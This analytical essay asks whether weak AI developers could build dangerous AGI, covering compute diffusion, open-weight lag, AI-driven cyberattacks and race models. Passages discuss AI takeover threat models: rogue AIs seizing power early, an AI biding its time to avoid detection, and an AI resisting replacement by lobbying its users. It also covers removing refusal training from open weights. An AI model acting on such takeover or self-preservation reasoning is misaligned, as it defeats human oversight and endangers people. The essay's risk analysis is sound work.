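Yudkowsky has joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He calls this Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the original Moore's Law, which describes the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Because very few people are at the top of the range, a small drop in the skill required can multiply the number of people who have it. IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose, for illustration, that destroying the world took an IQ of 145 in 2008, when about one person in 740 would have qualified. By 2026 the threshold would have fallen to 133, and about one person in 72 would qualify, roughly ten times as many.

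In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build by brute force, but that there is no known reason why it should make the AI friendlier.

Using more computing power has worked very well, but it hasn't put developers on more equal terms, because the amount a leading model needs has grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a difference partly due to American export controls. Computing power is also an unreliable substitute for skill. By Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimates, Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month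 later, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper training need not help small developers overtake large ones. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, training a model to a given level of performance costs less. This has an access effect, since more developers can afford that level, and a performance effect, since every developer gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

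Suppose the cost of training a model to a given standard falls to a third every year. If a leading lab spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower with $10 million must wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold before it can match the result, which takes ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, the leading lab can use another $1 billion to do a hundred times as much effective training as before, so the follower is still behind by a factor of 100. If the lab has also raised its budget, the gap is larger.

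On this account, the leader-only and weak-developer views are both partly right, because the leaders reach a dangerous capability first and others reach it eventually. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the leaders should test their models for emerging risks and share what they find, while governments prepare for the same capabilities to become widely available. If some fixed level of ability is enough for a catastrophe, even a permanent lead offers little reassurance, because cheaper training lets more and more developers reach that level however far ahead the leader is.

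### Using other people's work

Followers usually take less than 4.2 years, partly because they rarely start from nothing. They can use a published method instead of discovering it themselves. With an open-weight model, they also avoid the cost of training, and they can change the model as they like.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that someone with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Once the weights are public, the original developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban anyone or withdraw it.

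Distillation can take very little computing power. In early 2025, researchers from Stanford and several other institutions collected 1,000 questions, with worked answers from one of Google's reasoning models. They used these to further train a model that Alibaba had released. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. In scores collected by Epoch AI, Alibaba's model got 47 percent on a test of graduate-level science, and the new model, s1-32B, got about 60 percent.

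The 26 minutes understate the work involved. Alibaba and Google had already done almost all the expensive work, and the researchers had chosen their 1,000 questions carefully from about 59,000. A less able team could have copied the procedure once the researchers had published it, but probably wouldn't have thought of it.

A weak team could gain even more from a stolen model. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The leading labs guard their best models much more closely, but using a stolen one would take far less skill than making it.

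### Getting the skill from AI

A team without good engineers can now also use AI for engineering work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete only apprentice-level security tasks in 2023, but in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent. METR has since measured time horizons far longer than an hour.

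Much of the work of training a model is programming, so AI models that can write code remove a real obstacle for an inexperienced team. But someone who can't read the code may not notice when it is wrong, and today's models are still poor at choosing which experiments to run, which is probably what such a team most needs help with.

AI may also help weak developers more with capability than with safety, because a computer can easily check whether a training change has raised a model's test score, but not whether the model has acquired unintended aims. If so, a weak team with good AI tools would improve its models faster than it learned to control them, as people who hold the weak-developer view fear. This is only an inference from what the tools do well, and better tools for testing models could change that balance.

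### How far behind are the followers?

The capability lag is how long a follower takes to match what a leading lab has reached. Researchers usually measure it by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models had taken to match the best models on its capabilities index since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but for a while in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

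Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 estimate of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treated the difference as not significant if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

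That test favors the followers, because a model that loses 19 times out of 20 is probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the highest score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Because the method changed, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence about whether followers are falling further behind.

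*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Any single figure depends on how recently an open-weight developer has released a model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, which suggests that money alone doesn't keep a developer close to the best models.

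Dangerous skills may spread at a different rate from general ability. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest needed deep knowledge of security. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

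GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

The results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another model in the same study, depended on the test. On the short tasks it matched a model from five months earlier. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking even when it was new. A follower's model may have most of the separate skills and still be unable to combine them in a long attack. AISI gives the network tests less weight, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.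 The networks also had no active defenders. But AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

Other evaluators got somewhat different answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found that its hacking skills resembled those of Opus 4.6, in line with AISI's results on short tasks, but that its overall ability was closer to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index of hacking skill to compare the later GLM-5.3 with closed models. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported results from three new, better-defended networks and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

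| Measured by | When | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | 2026 | General | about 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | about 3 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
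| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | about 5 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that followers are further behind on hacking than in general, while CAISI's suggest they are less far behind. This may be partly because the leaders improve in jumps. AISI described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest advances in hacking ability it had seen. The same follower can look close just before such a jump and far behind just after it.

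That jump reached developers behind the frontier fairly quickly. Five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI.

For a developer with almost no money, the more relevant measure is what a home computer can run. Epoch AI studied this in August 2025, using a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500. The card has enough memory to run a compressed model with roughly 40 billion parameters. The best models of that size performed as well as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about seven months on two sets of exam questions and twelve on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

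Large companies such as Alibaba, Google and LG made most of these small models, and none of the models was trained on a gaming card. The finding shows how soon an ordinary person can use a capability that was recently the best in the world, but not that such a person could create it.

### What the measurements miss

Most of these figures probably understate the true gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for the public ones. A test that developers are unlikely to have trained for might measure the gap better. Epoch AI ran one such test using 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

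Leading labs also withhold some of their best models from the public. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Raschka's comparison counts only models that the public can use. If a leading lab had reached the same score privately three months before release, the lag would be about six months instead of 93 days.

Other biases make the gap between the leading labs and their followers look larger than it is. Followers also hold models back. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but didn't publish its weights until weeks later. In 2025, Epoch AI also lacked enough test results to score several of the newest open-weight models, which probably widened the apparent gap. These biases are probably small compared with the effect of whatever the leading labs have not released.

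### What it costs to copy

The efforts to match GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, are a well-documented example of how followers catch up. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied the organizations that built similar models. Most were large technology companies or labs with wealthy backers, and Cottier found that they differed from everyone else mainly in their access to computing power. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out to reproduce GPT-3 and by February 2022 had a model about a ninth of its size.

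Meta released OPT-175B, a full-sized equivalent of GPT-3, to researchers in May 2022. OpenAI had published an outline of the method two years earlier, and Meta had plenty of money and expertise, but hardware failures still forced its team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. A team that had never trained a large model would have found this very difficult, even with the same chips.

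The same computation is far cheaper now. DeepSeek priced the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, other models would cost about this much:

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Cost at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $530,000 |
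| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $10 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $110 million |

Smaller models are cheaper still. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reproduced its 2019 model GPT-2 in a day for $672. He published the code, so far less skilled people can repeat the work.

Kimi K2.5 is an example of how much computation a skilled follower can save. Less than six months after GPT-5, it scored within the margin of error of GPT-5's result with about an eleventh of the computation. If the computation needed for a given score fell to a third each year, as in the earlier example, an elevenfold saving would take about 2.2 years, so Kimi's developer, Moonshot, probably benefited from more than general improvements in training efficiency. It may have learned from published work or from other models' outputs, or tuned Kimi for the tests. Epoch AI's estimate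 of GPT-5's computation is also speculative, and OpenAI may have used more than that score required.

All these prices cover only the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Followers can skip many of those experiments, as DeepSeek could with R1, which helps explain why they spend much less than the leaders' billions. A weak team that relies on this saving is unlikely to be the first to build AGI, but it could still be dangerous if it copied a careful lab's discovery without taking the same precautions.

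### Could very many people do it?

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) considers an extreme version of this possibility, in which a very large number of people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal was unsure whether this scenario deserved separate attention from the more familiar worry about a race among a few developers, but listed conditions that would make it likely.

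The scenario depends on safe AGI being considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. This is probably true, since even the leading labs have not solved alignment, and a developer who ignores it avoids that work.

Bergal also thought the scenario more likely if software, rather than computing power, limited progress. This condition looks mostly false at the frontier. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year, while Bogaart and colleagues put growth in the world's new AI computing capacity at about 2.5-fold. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a few companies are taking a growing share. The condition is closer to true for followers, as the efficiency of Kimi K2.5 shows.

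Another condition is that the computing power available to individuals grows rapidly and that unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI. Individuals can now run models that would have been among the best in the world a year earlier, but they can't train them. The part about existing techniques looks much more plausible than it did in 2020, since developers have made enormous progress by scaling up and refining methods they already had.

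Finally, Bergal supposed that organizations would be bad at keeping software secret for long, because their security is poor or because someone might even use extortion to get it. A lag of several months is consistent with that but doesn't prove that anything leaked, since a capable follower can also work out a method for itself. Bergal also pointed to strong norms of openness in AI research, but the leading labs have since become much more secretive, and now mainly their followers publish the weights of powerful models.

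In 2020, Bergal observed that smaller teams were close behind the large organizations and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. This is still true, but the teams closest behind are now well-funded companies with excellent researchers. The measurements also track only the best open-weight model at any given time, so they leave out everyone who tried and did badly.

A state-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-40B in May 2023. The model scored 104 on Epoch AI's index, when GPT-4 had already scored 126. That 22-point gap is nearly three times the recent average for the best open-weight models. The institute had money and trained researchers, so a weaker team starting from scratch would probably have done worse.

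For now, a team of modest skill is unlikely to be able to train a dangerous model from scratch. It would have a much better chance of producing one by taking a strong open-weight model, removing the safeguards, training it a little further and giving it the tools to act by itself. How dangerous the result could be would depend mostly on the original model, and only a few highly skilled companies can make the best models.

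## If a leading lab gets there first, do the followers still matter?

A few people will be able to build AGI before very many can. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, made this point in a comment on Bergal's 2020 post, and it is probably the best reply to the weak-developer view. He thought one of those few would probably go ahead, and that once an AGI existed, "things will either get a lot worse or a lot better very quickly." Careless developers who followed would then come too late to make much difference.

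This reply is consistent with AGI being easy to copy and with plenty of reckless people wanting to copy it. But it assumes that the leader is far enough ahead to act before anyone catches up, and that AGI changes the world fast enough for that head start to matter. For things to get better, the leader must also be able and willing to protect everyone else. A much worse outcome requires no such goodwill, so the pessimistic half of Kokotajlo's claim is easier to defend.

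### Would one of the first few go ahead?

Another reader of Bergal's post questioned whether anyone would build AGI as soon as they could. If laws forbade it, or if people widely understood the danger, perhaps only one in a hundred of those able to build an unaligned AGI would do so. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one of n developers would build it is 1 − 0.99^n, which passes one half at n = 69. By then AGI would be within reach of many people, as Bergal feared.

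Another reader doubted the figure of one in a hundred, having met two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One said it was morally good for AGI to make the universe more complex. The other was "prepared to walk over bodies to build this thing." The reader admitted that these two were probably not typical. Since then, though, several very rich companies have declared AGI their aim, so the first few developers seem unlikely to hold back for long unless governments make them.

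Kokotajlo himself described two ways in which many people might become able to build AGI at about the same time. Governments might successfully ban AGI research for some years while computers kept improving, so that many people could build AGI when the ban failed. Or the world might already have far more computing power than AGI needs when somebody finds the missing method and fails to keep it secret.

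### How large a lead, and how fast a change?

On most measures, followers are now three to seven months behind the leading labs. Whether they would still matter after a leading lab builds AGI depends on how much that lab could do with it in that time.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps build better AI, which is then even better at building the next generation. If this made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. If progress only doubled in speed, the lead would equal one year.

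In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Even that might be too slow for Kokotajlo's argument. If the acceleration took most of those five years, a follower six months behind the leader would reach the same level of AI near the start of it.

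Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people. These delays are a particular problem for the optimistic half of the claim, since protecting the world takes a lot of physical and administrative work.

Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A rival that stole the leader's model would no longer be behind, at least until the leader built a better one.

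One of Bergal's readers doubted that the first AGI would have much influence even while it was ahead. Suppose a single AGI costs $10 billion to deploy, 100 slightly worse systems cost $100 million each, and a million systems slightly worse than those cost $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, so the best system accounts for only a third of the spending. The reader thought the weaker systems together would be more powerful than the best one.

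This example assumes that the best system is expensive to run. If most of the cost is in developing it, as with today's language models, its owner can run huge numbers of copies, and the first AGI matters much more. Someone replied that AGIs would cooperate so well that even the cheap ones might join a conspiracy led by the best, in which case followers would be adding members to it. The original commenter thought this less likely, because developers adapt their systems to different tasks and customers won't pay for an AI that may not help them.

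### The leader causes the disaster

The leading lab might itself build an AI that nobody can control. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If such a system took over, the failings of weaker developers would hardly matter any more, though competition from them might have rushed the leader into building it. Researchers try to measure this effect with race models.

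Followers could also end up running a rogue AI that they had no hope of building themselves. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term AI risk, who suggested that such an AI might send its source code and detailed instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world.

### The leader stops everyone else

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A developer or government with such a lead could prevent later disasters by disabling other projects, controlling the supply of advanced chips, or keeping its own AI far enough ahead to defeat anything built afterwards.

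Rendall and colleagues describe how a sufficiently advanced AI might locate and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defense. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter anyone. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such plans even if a superintelligence made them.

Rivals might also attack the leader before it succeeds. States that feared losing the balance of power for good have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, since policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Even a leader that meant to protect everyone could therefore provoke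 a war if other countries believed it might succeed.

Even if the plan worked, it would be a seizure of power. An organization able to shut down every AGI project could shut down many other things too, and most people under its authority would never have agreed to it. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If they get it, an AI that obeyed perfectly would make its owner's ambitions more dangerous.

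Someone who thinks the alternative is extinction may still consider temporary domination the lesser evil. Governments already try to stop one another from acquiring nuclear weapons, and many people are glad they do. But most countries have signed a treaty accepting those limits, whereas a leader acting alone would impose its own.

A leader might use its advantage more modestly. According to Rendall and colleagues, AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let countries make binding commitments. This seems much easier to justify than a takeover, but it would require other governments to cooperate, and negotiations might take longer than followers need to catch up.

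### The leader is safe, but others are not

Bergal had already described a case in which someone builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from an unsafe one built soon afterwards. Kokotajlo acknowledged that this went against his claim that things would quickly get much better or much worse, and considered the case plausible enough to deserve more thought.

Weak developers matter most in this case. How likely it is depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending. For example, someone who wants to start a pandemic needs one suitable pathogen, while defenders have to protect billions of people from it.

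### Would flawed AIs give a warning first?

Followers might make the world safer if their AIs fail. Very intelligent people often do foolish things, and AIs probably will too. If many AIs of uneven quality exist before the best one does, a flawed system might try to seize power too early, fail in public and frighten governments into acting. People who write about AI risk call such a failure a warning shot.

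The first attempt is likely to come from an overconfident AI. Suppose 100 hostile AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare, and the right answer is ten. If their estimates are normally distributed around ten with a standard deviation of two, the lowest will on average be about five, so the first attacker will have prepared for only about half the time it needs. With three AIs, the lowest estimate will average 8.3 years.

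A warning is therefore more likely when there are many hostile AIs of different kinds. If a few labs train nearly all of them with similar methods, the AIs may make the same errors, and copies of a single model might all make the same estimate.

A reply to Bergal's post gave another reason to doubt that there will be a warning shot. By the time an AI is smart enough to do serious damage, it may also be smart enough to realize that people would punish it, and so bide its time.

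yrimon, in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, suggests why even a fairly sensible AI might act early. Its developer's next model could replace it and pursue different aims, so it might make a desperate attempt to prevent that model's release. It could, for example, urge all its users to contact their politicians. yrimon thinks this would be a "fire alarm for AGI," because it would show that today's AI was afraid of tomorrow's. One reader doubted that an AI would care so much about preserving its goals.

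yrimon's main argument, though, is that a weak AGI may be enough for a catastrophe. It wouldn't need to invent new biotechnology if it could bribe people into starting a nuclear war. On this account, an important threshold is the point at which an AI can get away with acting against people's wishes, and it might reach that point well before it could outwit humanity in general. A commenter agreed that humanity already has weapons capable of destroying it, but added that an AI would have little reason to kill everyone until robots could maintain the infrastructure it runs on.

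If yrimon is right, the first serious attempt by a flawed AI might succeed, and nobody would get to learn from it. That would strengthen the view that a weakly competent developer could create dangerous AGI, because a system well below the best could do the damage.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These leading companies kept releasing new models afterwards. Such mild warnings evidently don't frighten people enough to stop development, and a larger incident might do irreversible harm.

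### What has happened in cybersecurity

In hacking, a leading lab has already reached a dangerous capability first and tried to use it to protect others, and followers then began to catch up. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in important software. In August, Zhipu AI said it would hold back the weights of its own model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

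Defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a model with some of Mythos Preview's skills. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a head start, but Anthropic could not stop Zhipu AI from publishing its own model.

A simple example shows why the length of the head start matters. Suppose a leading lab builds a model that can break into most of the world's computers, and defenders begin fixing the weaknesses at once. If the work takes twelve months and followers match the model after six, the world is exposed for six months:

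exposure = hardening time − lag = 12 − 6 = 6 months.

If the lag were only four months, the exposure would last eight months. If the lag were unchanged but defenders could finish in five months, there would be no exposure. In practice, hardening is gradual. If defenders worked at a steady rate over the original timeline, half the weaknesses would remain when the followers arrived, and on average a quarter would remain over the following six months. The danger would also begin earlier if the leader misused its own model or if someone stole it.

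Some defenders have fixed vulnerabilities very quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

The wider record is less encouraging. Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, the people who look after code that anyone can use and modify, and keeps a public ledger of what it has found. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

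| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The reported total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws, up from about one in sixteen in May, when the figures were 97 out of 1,596 (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). They fixed 532 more over the next 164 days. At that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if Anthropic found nothing new.

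The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked just 15 more as fixed.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that maintainers have published fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the ledger lists 217 flaws as "fixed". Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its products.

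Many of the remaining findings may not be dangerous. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to decide on nine. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic.

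Even with these corrections, finding flaws has become much faster than checking and fixing them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said its bottleneck was the human capacity to validate findings. A more powerful model wouldn't by itself give maintainers more time to read reports, so the leader's technical advantage may do little to shorten the hardening period.

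Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. They can exploit that flaw until the fix reaches users, a period that Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call the patch gap in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. In their experiments, GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Epoch AI puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each. Just loading a malicious page could have let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords.

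This was an experiment, not an attack on real users, but it is a serious warning about the third ending. Mozilla had early access to a leading model and fixed bugs extraordinarily fast, yet it still left an opening that anyone with a follower's model and a modest budget might have used.

### Are attackers taking advantage?

For most of 2026, software makers fixed record numbers of flaws without a matching rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that as late as November 3, experts had not yet seen such a rise, though officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were warning that attacks would increase in the coming months.

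Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. The software works quickly, searches exhaustively and costs little to run on a large scale.

The rise began soon after GLM-5.3 became available, but the NCSC did not attribute it to any particular model. The reference to resold access also suggests that open-weight developers are not the only source. Still, followers' downloadable models have made attacks cheaper and harder to shut off.

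The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The automated attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier. This is good evidence that a world with capable open models need not be defenseless. But organizations have tolerated some of these weaknesses, including forgotten keys and unprotected connections, for years. Although most organizations could afford the defenses, those that never adopt them remain unprotected.

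Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes from an AI. A criminal whose AI crashes somebody else's server can try another one, but a hospital can't risk having its systems shut down by an experimental AI.

### From criminals to a misaligned AGI

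All this evidence about attacks concerns misuse rather than misalignment. But a misaligned AGI trying to gain money, computing power or copies of itself could exploit the same weaknesses, which would stay open because repairs are slow. The incidents during the summer evaluations support this, since most of those models also got in by basic means. Better passwords and faster updates would help protect against both criminals and rogue AIs.

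The lag figures also carry over reasonably well. If followers can match a leader's hacking skills within months, they may soon match whatever other abilities make an AGI hard to control. This doesn't show that their systems would have harmful aims. A follower's model might be powerful and obedient, in which case the danger would come from whoever was using it.

The NCSC's reassurance applies much less well to a misaligned AGI. Criminals usually want a profit, so a defense that makes most attacks unprofitable may be good enough even if some succeed. A misaligned AGI might keep trying as long as it was running, and a single success might let it copy itself beyond anyone's control. It would also have good reason to avoid detection. Good security practice protects against the familiar weaknesses that today's attackers use, but a sufficiently capable AI could find new ones or manipulate the people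 responsible for security.

Cybersecurity may also be an unusually favorable case for defenders. Once a software maker has a fix, it can send it to millions of computers in a day. Nobody can update human immune systems that way, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI will help attackers most by enabling them to invent biological weapons. If hardening against such threats takes years, a leader six months ahead can't finish the work before its followers catch up.

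## What do mathematical models of the race say about weaker competitors?

A weak competitor might cause a disaster with its own system or by making a stronger rival hurry. Race models help distinguish these two possibilities. They are simple games in which each developer decides how careful to be, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. Nearly all assume a safety-performance trade-off, meaning that effort spent on safety slows a developer down.

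### A race in which only the winner can do harm

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much later work builds on. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

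Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety of 0.7, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.5 and chooses a safety of 0.2. The weaker team wins by 0.3 to 0.1, and its AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Under these rules, a weaker team can therefore win by taking less care. Whether this happens depends on how the stronger team responds.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

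If they know nothing, not even how good they are themselves, they all choose the same s. A team that lowered its safety by a tiny amount ε would raise its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e if the AI works, which it does with probability s, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain equals the loss when

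s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

In one model of the race, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x ÷ (e(n − 1) + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is how much each team minds a rival winning. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of ∆ ÷ e, where ∆ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 0.3 chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3, so the second team has no reason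 to try to overtake. At the maximum enmity of 1, a leader with the same lead would choose a safety level of only 0.3.

Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall chance of a disaster:

| What teams know | Disaster risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ ÷ (en) |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ ÷ ((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ ÷ (e(n + 1)) |

These formulas hold while µ is small enough that no team chooses complete safety. When capabilities are public and µ is greater than e, the risk is higher than the formula gives by (µ − e)^(n+1) ÷ (e(n + 1)µ^n). At an enmity of 1, the results are:

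| Teams | µ | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

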